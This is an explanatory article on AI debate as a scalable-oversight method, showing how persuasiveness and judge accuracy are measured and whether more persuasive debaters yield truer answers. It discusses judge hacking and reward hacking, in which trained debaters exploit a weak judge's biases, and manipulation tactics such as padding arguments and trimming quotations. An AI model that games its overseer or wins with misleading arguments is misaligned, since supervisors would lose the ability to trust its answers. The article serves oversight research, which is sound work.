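# Does a debater's persuasiveness track truth after training? Measures, experiments and limits

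## What debate training rewards and what it is meant to produce

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions that their supervisors cannot check. Two models argue against each other, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The reward depends only on this verdict, so training makes the winner's behavior more likely and the loser's less likely. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to supervise systems whose work is too difficult for the supervisor to evaluate, a problem that researchers now call scalable oversight.

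A model gets the same reward for winning with a false answer as for winning with a true one. Training therefore directly strengthens persuasiveness, meaning how often the judge rules for a debater, whether or not its side is true. The designers want true answers and expect to get them as a by-product, because they think an honest debater will usually beat a dishonest one.

### The game and its premise

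In the original version of debate, two models see a question and each states an answer. The answers may agree, so neither model has to defend a false one. The models then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum. After training, the models can skip the debate, since users need only the opening answer.

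A weak judge might be enough if the debaters can narrow their dispute to a claim the judge can check. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. One debater, Alice, claims to know exactly how many primes lie below some enormous number, and the judge cannot count them. But Alice must also state how many fall in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false too, and her opponent, Bob, points to a false one. They repeat this with the half Bob picks, and after n rounds a dispute about 2^n numbers has shrunk to one about a single number, which the judge can test. Because this process would expose a false total, Alice does best to give the true count at the start.

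The general result borrows from complexity theory and assumes a judge, H, who can run only quick checks (computations whose time grows as a polynomial in the size of the question q). A judge who inspects a single model's answer, x, can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", the class known as NP. If an opponent can give one reply, y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", which is believed to be a wider class. With polynomially many alternating turns, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

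That guarantee doesn't extend to real debates, because the proof assumes debaters who never miss the best move and a judge who never errs on the final check. Seven years later, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still described it as unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power. One known difficulty is that a debater can break a problem into many sub-claims, one of which is false, without either side being able to feasibly work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) aims to reduce this problem.

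The case for debate in ordinary language rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. A judge who already believes one debater's false opening claim may be hard to move, whatever the other debater replies. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) recommends treating the judge as a parameter of the game, so that changing the judge changes the game and its payoffs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debates helped human judges but gave mixed results when weaker language models judged, although the same model supplied the debaters in both cases.

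The rules of the debate also matter. In a small 2018 experiment, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, and one of them argued for the wrong digit. The lies that succeeded tended to be claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because their rules let debaters reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest program could not point to the black gap that rules out an 8.

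Current training often gives the players unequal roles. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to act both as proposer, which writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and as critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker judge votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes favour the proposer, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. As is normal in this research, the judge stays frozen during training, so the debaters can exploit its systematic mistakes. Researchers call this judge hacking. When it happens, reward rises while accuracy, or the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, falls.

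### Persuasion, truth and manipulation

The reward lumps together whether an argument persuades the judge, whether its claim is true, and whether what persuaded the judge bears on the question. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes arguments about a science-fiction story in which the narrator, Corrigan, meets Ildwar Gorb, who claims to come from an Earth-like planet. A debater argues that Corrigan does not see Gorb as a hero, and quotes Corrigan's curt dismissal, "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." Assume that the debater's answer is right. If the quotation convinces the judge, all three are true of the argument.

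Suppose the same debater doubles the length of its argument without adding evidence. Khan and colleagues found that language models acting as judges favour longer arguments, even when they are worse, so the longer version may well win more often. Its claim is still true, but the extra persuasiveness comes from length, which would have helped the other side just as much.

The opponent might quote Corrigan as saying that he "could appreciate his cleverness intellectually" and leave out the start of the sentence, where Corrigan says that he "wasn't buying it". A judge persuaded by the shortened quotation has accepted an argument for a false claim. A debater with the true answer can also lose by arguing badly or choosing a weak quotation.

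Manipulation depends on how an argument persuades, and a debater can use it to defend a true or a false answer. A rough test is whether the feature that persuaded the judge would have been just as persuasive if the claim were false. By this test, padding is manipulative even when it supports a true answer. Counting correct verdicts will not reveal cases where the judge was right for a bad reason.

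Irving and colleagues list among their worries that training superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous". They considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to base such a reward on, and because two debaters with a shared interest could settle on lies that sound consistent. Instead, they rely on the opposing debater to counter the danger. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the New York University team that ran some of the main experiments gave a similar answer when asked about manipulation. He said that one has to rely on the other debater to point it out, with help from rules of good-faith argument that the judge enforces.

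That remedy works well against the trimmed quotation, because the opponent only has to supply the missing half of the sentence, but less well against padding. An opponent can object that an argument is long and empty, but a judge that systematically favors longer arguments would have to accept the objection and then correct for its own bias.

### Consultancy, or debate without the opponent

To test whether having an opponent keeps debaters honest, researchers can remove the opponent and change as little else as possible. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced a protocol that does this, called consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can question the consultant and then chooses between the two answers. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's space per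 turn so that judges would read about as much in either protocol. Khan and colleagues did the same, allowing 300 words per argument for a consultant and 150 for each debater.

The even split makes the accuracy figures for consultancy and debate comparable. A judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time, the same as a judge who guessed in either setting.

Consultancy also stands in for the widely used method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF, because it requires the expert to argue for a falsehood in half the sessions. An ordinary RLHF assistant misleads its raters only where training happens to push it that way, and it may well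 be right more than half the time. A protocol could therefore beat consultancy without beating ordinary human feedback. Some recent work also uses other comparisons. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes a judge who sees only the problem and the proposed answer, and Kenton and colleagues train a proposer that faces the same judge with no critic.

### Stories that the judge cannot read

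To test this, researchers need judges who know less than the debaters. In 2018 that was hard to arrange with AI, because existing systems were weaker than people at most tasks. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that their advantage is knowledge rather than better reasoning. In the most common version, the hidden-text setting, the debaters can read a story and the judge sees only their arguments and quotations.

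The stories come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset built from 381 texts that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Writers read a whole text, then wrote questions about it, each with four possible answers. Annotators with unlimited time answered the questions, and a majority vote of their answers and the writer's own label determined the correct one. They also picked the best "distractor", the most tempting wrong answer. Other annotators had 40 seconds to skim the text and five more to choose an answer. The questions that most of this second group got wrong make up the hard subset, about half of the 6,737 questions.

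For their debates, Michael and colleagues cut each hard question down to the correct answer and the best distractor, as did Khan and colleagues. Both groups used only old science-fiction stories, whose plots a judge is unlikely to know. This seems to have worked, since judges in Michael and colleagues' debates began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases.

A strong wrong answer also gives the debater who must defend it some evidence to use, since a long story usually contains a few lines that support it. Khan and colleagues found that current models, whose training favours honesty, often concede when they have to argue for something indefensible. The judge then looks accurate without having had to weigh opposing arguments.

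Quotations are the judge's only link to the text, so a program checks them. When a debater marks a passage as a quotation, the program used by Khan and colleagues looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labels the passage verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't, and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a tool, the debater on the wrong side could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. The program checks only the wording, so Corrigan's half-sentence about Gorb's cleverness would pass.

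This setting is harsher than the 2018 game in one respect, because the experimenters assign the sides and one debater must always defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues did the same in their own tests. They reasoned that if the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. The setting is also narrower than the problem it models. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters surpass the judge only in access to information, while future models may also reason better and may know things that they cannot support with a quotation.

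### Why the answer key stays out of training

Persuasiveness is a practical measure because it requires only judges' verdicts. The tasks that debate is meant for, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents, have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues remark that if they had one, developers would train on it directly and wouldn't need a judge. On such tasks, a developer can observe how often a debater wins against various opponents, but not how accurate it is. The developer therefore can't identify the most accurate version of the model during a training run and stop there, before judge hacking begins.

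A debater's win rate can rise because it has become better at finding the decisive quotation or because it has become better at padding its arguments. To tell these apart, researchers need to know which verdicts were right, so they run experiments on tasks with an answer key, such as QuALITY questions or mathematics problems. They train the debaters on the judge's approval alone and use the key only to score the results. The experiments must first establish whether judges become more accurate as training makes debaters more persuasive. If they do, win rates deserve some trust on tasks where nobody has the answers, though this extrapolation is riskier the less the new task resembles a short story with checkable quotations.

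## How persuasiveness and accuracy are measured

Khan and colleagues defined measures of persuasiveness and accuracy, and later work on reading tasks has largely kept their definitions.

### From win rates to ratings

Take N questions with two candidate answers each. Debater D1 defends the first answer to every question and debater D2 defends the second. D1's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer:

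ω(D1, D2) = (number of questions on which the judge picks D1's answer) / N

This figure partly reflects the answers D1 happened to get, since some are easier to defend than others. Khan and colleagues therefore run each match twice, exchanging the sides, and average the results:

ω̄(D1, D2) = ½ [ω(D1, D2) + (1 − ω(D2, D1))]

The second term is D1's win rate when it argues for the second set of answers. If D1 wins 70% of its debates with one set and 40% with the other, its average win rate is 55%. This is above 50%, so D1 counts as more persuasive than D2.

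An Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess, combines results against many opponents. Each debater gets a number, E, and the difference between two ratings predicts the averaged win rate:

ω̄(D1, D2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of 64%, a lead of 200 predicts 76%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary. Khan and colleagues assigned a rating of zero to a plain version of the model Claude 2.1, then chose the ratings that minimised the sum of squared errors between predicted and observed win rates.

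Matching every pair of the 20 debaters would have taken 190 matches, so the study used a Swiss tournament, in which each debater meets opponents of similar standing, and stopped after four rounds and 40 matches. The choice of rating formula seems to matter little here, since a different system, TrueSkill, ranked the debaters in the same order.

The choice of judge matters more. A GPT-3.5-Turbo debater won 18% of the time against a GPT-4-Turbo debater when GPT-4-Turbo judged, but 30% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Under the Elo formula, those win rates imply rating gaps of about 262 and 144 points. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern across the tournament, where debaters' ratings covered a wider range when the judge was stronger. Elo gains measured under different judges are therefore not directly comparable.

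Definitions of a win also differ. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, use a judge that gives a probability for each answer. Two models debate a question twice, swapping sides, and a model wins if the judge's average confidence in it is above 50%. Suppose the judge gives a debater 90% in the first debate and 40% in the second. Khan and colleagues would count one win and one loss, while Arnesen and colleagues would average the two to 65% and count a single win. Arnesen and colleagues also convert each Elo rating into the chance of beating an average debater in their tournament and report that as the win rate, so a model's win rate depends on which other models took part.

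### Why accuracy comes from a model debating its copy

Measuring persuasiveness requires matches between different models. When a model debates a copy of itself, one copy wins and the other loses, so the model's average win rate is 50% however persuasive it is.

If the roles are unequal, as with a proposer and a critic, the proposer's win rate against a critic played by the same model can differ from 50%. This rate can also stay constant while both roles improve at the same pace. To test whether either role was still learning, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers from one point in training with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later points.

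Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the true answer, and it is best measured by having a model debate a copy of itself. If one debater is stronger, the judge will tend to look accurate when that debater defends the true answer and inaccurate when it defends the false one, so the result reflects the difference in skill more than the effect of debate. Copies have the same skill, so any tendency for the judge to favor the true answer must come from the sides they defend.

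Khan and colleagues used 291 questions for the matches between different models and a separate 400 for the matches between copies of the same model. If they had used the same questions for both, a quirk of those questions could have affected both the ratings and the accuracy figures, and made the link between them look stronger than it was.

### The correct-side advantage

With an answer key, researchers can give each debater two ratings: C for when it defends the true answer and I for when it defends the false one. If D1 has the true answer, the chance that it wins is

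1 / (1 + 10^((I2 − C1)/400))

where C1 is D1's rating on the true side and I2 is D2's rating on the false side. Now let D2 be a copy of D1. Both ratings belong to the same model, and the subscripts drop out. The true side's win rate is also the judge's accuracy, because the judge is right exactly when the true side wins. Writing A for the correct-side advantage, C − I, gives

predicted accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

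An advantage of 0 points predicts 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. An advantage of 100 points predicts 64%, and 200 points predicts 76%, which is about the accuracy Khan and colleagues measured for their most persuasive debaters. Beyond that, each further gain in accuracy requires a larger increase in advantage, and 90% accuracy requires an advantage of about 382 points.

This formula does not include the overall rating. Suppose a model starts with a rating of 50 on the true side and −50 on the false side, and training adds 300 points in total, split between the sides in one of three ways. The numbers below are invented, and the fourth column averages over both sides.

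| Points added (true side / false side) | New true-side rating | New false-side rating | Win rate against its untrained self | Predicted judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | −50 | 50% | 64% |
| 150 / 150 | 200 | 100 | 69% | 64% |
| 200 / 100 | 250 | 50 | 67% | 76% |
| 100 / 200 | 150 | 150 | 70% | 50% |

All three trained models beat the original about equally often, and a developer without an answer key could hardly tell them apart. Yet accuracy stays the same with one model, rises by 12 percentage points with another and drops to chance with the third. Accuracy stays the same when training improves a skill that helps both sides equally, such as writing fluently or sounding confident. That skill might add 150 points to the model's persuasiveness whichever answer it defends, but the model debates a copy of itself that has gained the same skill, so the two gains cancel. Accuracy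 improves only if the true side gains more than the false side, for instance because the model has become better at finding decisive quotations and the story contains more of them for the true answer.

The advantage can also grow because the false side gets worse, for example when debaters concede. Khan and colleagues saw a version of this when they gave the debater on the false side its own prompt with tips on deception. Accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. They recommend choosing prompts by overall rating instead, since a debater that concedes half its debates will have a low rating.

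The formula predicts accuracy from ratings fitted to other matches, so experimenters still have to measure accuracy directly. It also uses a single number for each side's skill in every debate, and the cancellation is less exact when rhetoric helps one side in some debates and the other side in others.

### Measures for open questions

When a proposer writes its own solution to a problem, there is no assigned true side to rate. Proposer accuracy, the share of solutions that are correct whatever the judge decides, is the measure closest to the purpose of debate. Kenton and colleagues count a solution as correct if its final answer matches the reference answer, so a proposer that reaches the right number by bad reasoning still gets credit.

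Training directly raises reward, which in these experiments combines the judge's votes with penalties for faulty formatting and for going over the word limit. A small rise in reward early in training might therefore mean only that the model has learned the format.

The remaining measures describe how well the judge separates correct solutions from wrong ones. The judge can accept a correct solution (a true positive, TP) or a wrong one (a false positive, FP), and it can reject a wrong solution (a true negative, TN) or a correct one (a false negative, FN). Judge accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by the total number of verdicts.

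In an invented case, 750 of 1,000 solutions are correct both before and after training. The approval rate, the share of solutions the judge accepts, stands in for the proposer's reward.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted (TP) | 675 | 730 |
| Wrong but accepted (FP) | 75 | 200 |
| Wrong and rejected (TN) | 175 | 50 |
| Correct but rejected (FN) | 75 | 20 |
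| Approval rate | 75% | 93% |
| Proposer accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 78% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| MCC | 0.60 | 0.29 |

Here the proposer has learned to get its solutions accepted without learning any mathematics. The judge used to accept 30% of wrong solutions and now accepts 80%. Its accuracy drops by only seven points, because three quarters of the solutions are correct and it accepts nearly all of those. A judge that accepted every solution without reading it would score 75%, only three points lower.

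The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, makes the damage easier to see:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts have no relation to correctness, and negative when the judge tends to get things backwards. It is 112,500 / 187,500, or 0.60, before training and 32,500 / 110,482, or about 0.29, afterwards. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as their sign of reward hacking. They chose it because it uses all four counts and because uneven classes affect it less than they affect accuracy. It also falls whether a proposer fools the judge into false positives or a critic fools it into false negatives.

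*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses macro-F1 instead. The F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) for correct solutions and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) for wrong ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, so the 250 wrong solutions count for as much as the 750 correct ones. In the example, the F1 score falls from 0.90 to 0.87 for correct solutions and from 0.70 to 0.31 for wrong ones. The paper also applies macro-F1 to the critic's decision to agree or disagree with the proposer, which makes it possible to check whether the critic has information the judge lacks.

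Macro-F1 has its own weakness, because it depends on how often the judge accepts solutions. Suppose half the solutions are correct and the judge guesses at random. Macro-F1 is 0.50 if the judge accepts 50% of them and 0.40 if it accepts 90%, while MCC is 0 in both cases. A protocol could therefore raise macro-F1 just by making judges accept fewer solutions, even if they got no better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. This probably doesn't explain the paper's main result. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong answers than in consultancy, but rejected roughly the same share of correct answers. If they had only become less willing to accept answers, they would have rejected more correct ones too.

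### What distorts the measures

**Shifting base rates.** In the reading experiments, one debater defends the true answer and one defends the false one, so the split is always even. On open problems, training changes the share of solutions that are correct, which moves the judge's scores even if the judge treats right and wrong solutions exactly as before. For example, the judge in the table accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones before training. If the share of correct solutions then rises from 75% to 95%, the same acceptance rates give an accuracy of 89% instead of 85% and an MCC of 0.39 instead of 0.60, without any hacking. The effect on MCC is small in the middle of the range (0.62 when 65% of solutions are correct and 0.60 when 75% are), but it could mislead researchers whose proposers are nearly always right. Reporting the two error rates separately avoids the problem,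 though wrong solutions may also become harder to spot as the proposer improves.

**Answer order.** Language models acting as judges often favor whichever answer appears in a particular position. In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers were swapped, despite being more than 98% confident. If the true answer usually came first, a bias toward the first position would inflate the judge's measured accuracy. To prevent this, the judge should read every transcript twice, once in each order. Exchanging the debaters' sides is a separate precaution that requires new debates, because the models have to argue for different answers. Averaging over both orders removes the false credit, but the judge is still biased. If it follows position in 20% of debates and is right in 80% of the rest, its measured accuracy is 74%.

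**Length.** Khan and colleagues told otherwise similar debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and the ratings rose with the word count. In their early experiments, debaters who revised their arguments in response to criticism won more often, but the revised arguments were also longer, so the team couldn't tell whether the revision or the added length was responsible. They settled on a target of 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150. When both debaters can pad equally, length raises persuasiveness without changing accuracy, much like the even split in the table of ratings. Between a proposer and a critic, the effects of padding may not cancel, since one role may have more room for it.

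**Agreeing with whoever speaks.** Arnesen and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right in only half the sessions. In consultancy this puts a ceiling on accuracy. Let p be the share of truthful consultants that the judge believes and q the share of untruthful ones. Then

consultant win rate = (p + q) / 2

judge accuracy = (p + 1 − q) / 2

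When the consultants' win rate, w, is above one half, accuracy can't exceed 1.5 − w, and it reaches that limit only if the judge believes every truthful consultant. For example, a judge that agrees with consultants 72% of the time can be right at most 78% of the time. So when accuracy falls as consultants become more persuasive, this limit may explain some of the fall. Debate has no such limit, because one debater's win is always the other's loss.

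Arnesen and colleagues dealt with this partly by training their judge on human verdicts, so that its confidence matched the even odds. They also added two fairer versions of consultancy. In the "ensembled" version, consultants argue for each answer in separate sessions, and the experimenters average the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives 80% to answer X after hearing X's case, and 70% to answer Y after hearing Y's case, then X wins with an average of 55%. Averaging largely cancels the judge's tendency to agree with whichever consultant it hears. In the "double" version, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant sees the other's. Comparing this version with debate shows how much the debaters' replies to each other contribute.

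A credulous judge can also distort debates. Khan and colleagues tested their judge by changing the labels on one debater's quotations from verified to unverified. With the first instructions they gave the judge, its accuracy hardly changed, so it was ignoring the labels, and an invented quotation would have worked as well as a real one. After they rewrote the instructions, accuracy rose when they marked the false side's quotations as unverified and fell when they did the same to the true side's.

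A judge that can answer the question alone may ignore the debate, and we then learn little about the debaters from its accuracy. Khan and colleagues first tried debate on general-knowledge tests, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. GPT-4 already scored above 70% unaided, and on nearly all of these tests debate did worse than letting it answer directly. This is one reason they moved to questions about stories hidden from the judge. Language-model judges who saw only the question and the two answers scored 48% on these, and human judges scored 60%, so people apparently got some help from the wording alone.

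On code and logic puzzles, the judge sees the whole problem and can try to solve it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges solved between 12.5% and 65.2% of the problems on their own, depending on the task and the model. The significance of an 80% accuracy would therefore depend heavily on how often the judge can solve the problems alone.

For this reason researchers often report the performance gap recovered:

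PGR = (accuracy under the protocol − baseline accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − baseline accuracy)

If the baseline is 50%, the ceiling is 90% and the protocol reaches 70%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. Experimenters choose the baseline and ceiling, and their choices differ between studies. For Khan and colleagues, the baseline is a judge who sees no arguments and the ceiling is one who reads the story, so PGR measures how much of the missing information debate supplies to the judge. Kenton and colleagues calculate PGR from proposer accuracy. Their baseline is a proposer trained without a critic, and their ceiling is one trained directly on the answer key. PGRs from the two studies therefore can't be compared.

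## Selecting more persuasive arguments without training

Researchers can make a debater more persuasive without changing the model. They have it write several arguments, use a second model to predict which one a judge would find most convincing, and enter only that one in the debate. The choice depends on the judge's expected approval, not on which answer is correct, so it favors the same kinds of argument as training on verdicts would, with much less compute. The claim that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate comes from an experiment of this kind.

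### Best-of-N and critique-and-refinement

The main method is best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of arguments the model writes before one goes forward. Khan and colleagues ran debates of three rounds. In each round, one debater's turn worked like this:

1. The debater writes N arguments for its side, each with private notes that the program strips out.
2. The quotation checker labels every quotation as verified or unverified.
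3. The program places each argument in the transcript opposite a stock reply: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
4. A preference model, which has not seen the story, reads the result and chooses answer A or B. The program records the probability it gives to the debater's answer.
5. The argument with the highest probability enters the real debate, and the program discards the rest.

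The stock reply is used because both debaters write at the same time, so the opponent's argument for that round is not yet available. GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the main judge, so the selection directly targeted the judge's own preferences.

In the dispute about whether Corrigan sees Gorb as a hero, one candidate argument built up to the curt "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." and scored 99.98%. Another quoted the whole sentence about Gorb's cleverness and scored about 95%, so the first was selected. Both scores are high because the stock reply doesn't rebut the arguments. In the opening round, selection therefore favors arguments that read well unopposed, whether or not they would remain persuasive after a good answer. The test gets somewhat harder in later rounds, when the transcript contains the opponent's earlier arguments.

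In critique-and-refinement, a critic model that can read the story writes several short critiques of the debater's argument. A preference model scores each critique by the probability it assigns to "yes" as the answer to whether the critique is helpful. The debater then rewrites its argument using the highest-scoring critique. Khan and colleagues also combined this method with best-of-N, choosing the best of four arguments, then the best of eight critiques, then the best of four rewrites. This takes 16 model calls, the same as best-of-16.

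Best-of-N gave more persuasive debaters than critiques did for the same number of calls. Khan and colleagues think this is because writing a useful critique is harder than recognizing a good argument. Critiques also led debaters to concede more often, since a critic could ask the debater on the false side for evidence that didn't exist. To limit concessions, the team told debaters not to concede and told critics to help build a case without quotations if the story had no supporting ones. A third method, showing the debater transcripts of past debates with the winner marked, barely helped with eight examples and did harm with 32.

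### The tournament of 20 debaters

The tournament used seven versions each of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and a plain Claude 1.3. The versions differed in selection method and number of samples. GPT-4-Turbo judged all the matches. The accuracy figures come from each model's debates with a copy of itself.

Debaters did better when they had the true answer, and this correct-side advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Judge accuracy rose with the rating too, and Khan and colleagues describe the correlation as strong. With GPT-4-Turbo debaters using best-of-16, the judge was right 76% of the time. It scored 48% with no help, 54% in consultancy and 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between knowing nothing and having the text. (Human judges reached 88% with the same debaters.)

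In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as selection made consultants more persuasive, because consultants arguing for the false answer gained more than those arguing for the true one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for true answers but badly for false ones, so arguments for false answers have more room to improve.

If that is right, it should also apply to debaters, and there is some evidence that it does. The preference model's scores for the 16 arguments a debater wrote for one turn varied more on the false side than on the true side. Picking the best of 16 should therefore help the false side more, at least until the opponent replies. Yet accuracy in debate went up. The obvious explanation is that the opponent also gets better arguments and can use them to expose a weak case. Consistent with this, the false side's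 scores fell from one round to the next while the true side's rose. But adding rounds did not make GPT-4-Turbo a more accurate judge, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after the second round. These results are hard to explain if accuracy went up because rebuttals expose weak cases.

The fall in consultancy accuracy is also less informative than it looks. Arnesen and colleagues object that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Under the limit explained earlier, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, so the low accuracy may mostly reflect a credulous judge. Khan and colleagues also fitted their trend line with an extra point at a win rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%, which is true by definition but helps to pull the line down.

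### How much of the trend comes from the choice of model

Training makes one model more persuasive, whereas the tournament mostly compares different models. Khan and colleagues report that the underlying model was the strongest indicator of persuasiveness. We can use their record of all 40 matches to roughly separate the model's effect from other effects. The table gives the first debater's win rate under three judges, which all read the same transcripts. The last column converts the win rate under GPT-4-Turbo to an Elo gap, using the formula given earlier.

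| First debater v. second debater | GPT-4-Turbo judge | Claude 2.1 judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo judge | Implied Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-16 v. plain GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% | 214 |
| Claude 2.1 best-of-4 v. plain Claude 2.1 | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% | 70 |
| GPT-4-Turbo best-of-16 v. GPT-4-Turbo best-of-4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% | 24 |
| GPT-4-Turbo best-of-16 v. GPT-4-Turbo best-of-8 | 50.4% | 50.5% | 51.1% | 3 |
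| Plain Claude 2.1 v. GPT-3.5-Turbo best-of-16 | 57.7% | 50.3% | 47.3% | 54 |
| Plain GPT-4-Turbo v. plain Claude 2.1 | 58.2% | 60.7% | 57.8% | 57 |

Adding up the gaps puts plain GPT-4-Turbo about 325 points above plain GPT-3.5-Turbo. Best-of-16 adds roughly another 70 points to GPT-4-Turbo, based on matches between versions of that model. So about four fifths of the gap between the bottom and top of the tournament comes from using a better model. These sums are crude, because each match has a margin of error of around 15 points and the errors accumulate, but even fairly large errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

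A better model reads more carefully and copies quotations more reliably, and these skills probably help the true side most. The correlation could therefore appear even if making a single model more persuasive did not improve accuracy. There is some evidence against this explanation, because accuracy still rose with win rate when Khan and colleagues plotted only the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. That plot also mixes two models, but the gap between them is much smaller.

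Arnesen and colleagues raise a related objection, that the trend is unclear among debaters at the level of GPT-4. This may be because the GPT-4-Turbo debaters in the table are too close together to reveal a slope, especially since accuracy measured on 400 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points. Best-of-8 is practically level with best-of-16, and best-of-32 is no better than either, perhaps because Khan and colleagues also raised the randomness of the samples at that size. The relation might continue among strong debaters or it might level off. Anyone who trains debaters today will start from models at or above this level, where the tournament provides the least evidence.

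### Does selection exploit one judge?

A selected argument might win because it suits the quirks of the model that selected it. Khan and colleagues checked this by having Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the transcripts. Both became more accurate as the debaters' ratings rose, though GPT-4-Turbo remained the most accurate judge throughout. The first row of the table also shows that arguments selected to persuade GPT-4-Turbo persuaded the other judges, though less strongly. A quirk peculiar to GPT-4-Turbo is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but all three judges could share a weakness, such as a bias towards confident prose.

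In another test, the team kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge but selected arguments with GPT-4-Base, the version of the model not trained to follow instructions. Accuracy was lower than before and rose less clearly with debater skill. If GPT-4-Turbo's own selections had mainly exploited its errors, switching to another selector should have made the judge more accurate, so this result is evidence against judge hacking. The evidence is weak because GPT-4-Base had a strong bias toward one answer position and may have been bad at choosing arguments. The comparison also reused the debaters' old ratings, although a new selector could have changed how persuasive the debaters were.

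### Quotations and the scope of the title

The quotation checker probably explains much of the trend. Khan and colleagues ran the debates again with quotations alone and with arguments alone. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone, so in this setting adding free argument to the quotations helped the false side on balance.

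Stronger debaters also used longer quotations, more verified quotations and fewer invented ones. Persuasiveness therefore rose together with the use of checkable evidence, and persuasiveness of that kind ought to favor the truth. On a question where debaters can't quote anything, a more persuasive model might only write better prose.

Khan and colleagues found the link between persuasiveness and more truthful answers on one dataset, QuALITY. They had earlier had GPT-4 debate general-knowledge questions in front of a weaker judge, Claude 2, and the debates did not help. They suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments. The paper's title uses the present tense, stating that debating with more persuasive models "leads to" more truthful answers. Readers objected when it appeared, and one proposed "led", which would have described the result accurately. The paper states the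 limits, but a policy reader who sees only the title could conclude that persuasive AI is generally safe.

A small independent replication got a result in the same direction as the original. On 15 QuALITY questions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, accuracy was higher when GPT-5-mini debated than when GPT-4.1-mini did. The experimenter ran it only once, and with so few questions, one changed verdict moves accuracy by almost seven percentage points. The replication also varied the debater model and kept the amount of selection fixed, so it can't show how much selection contributes.

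### Tasks where the judge sees the whole problem

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the relation holds more widely. They used three reading tasks in which the judge could not see the article, five tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and one task with images.

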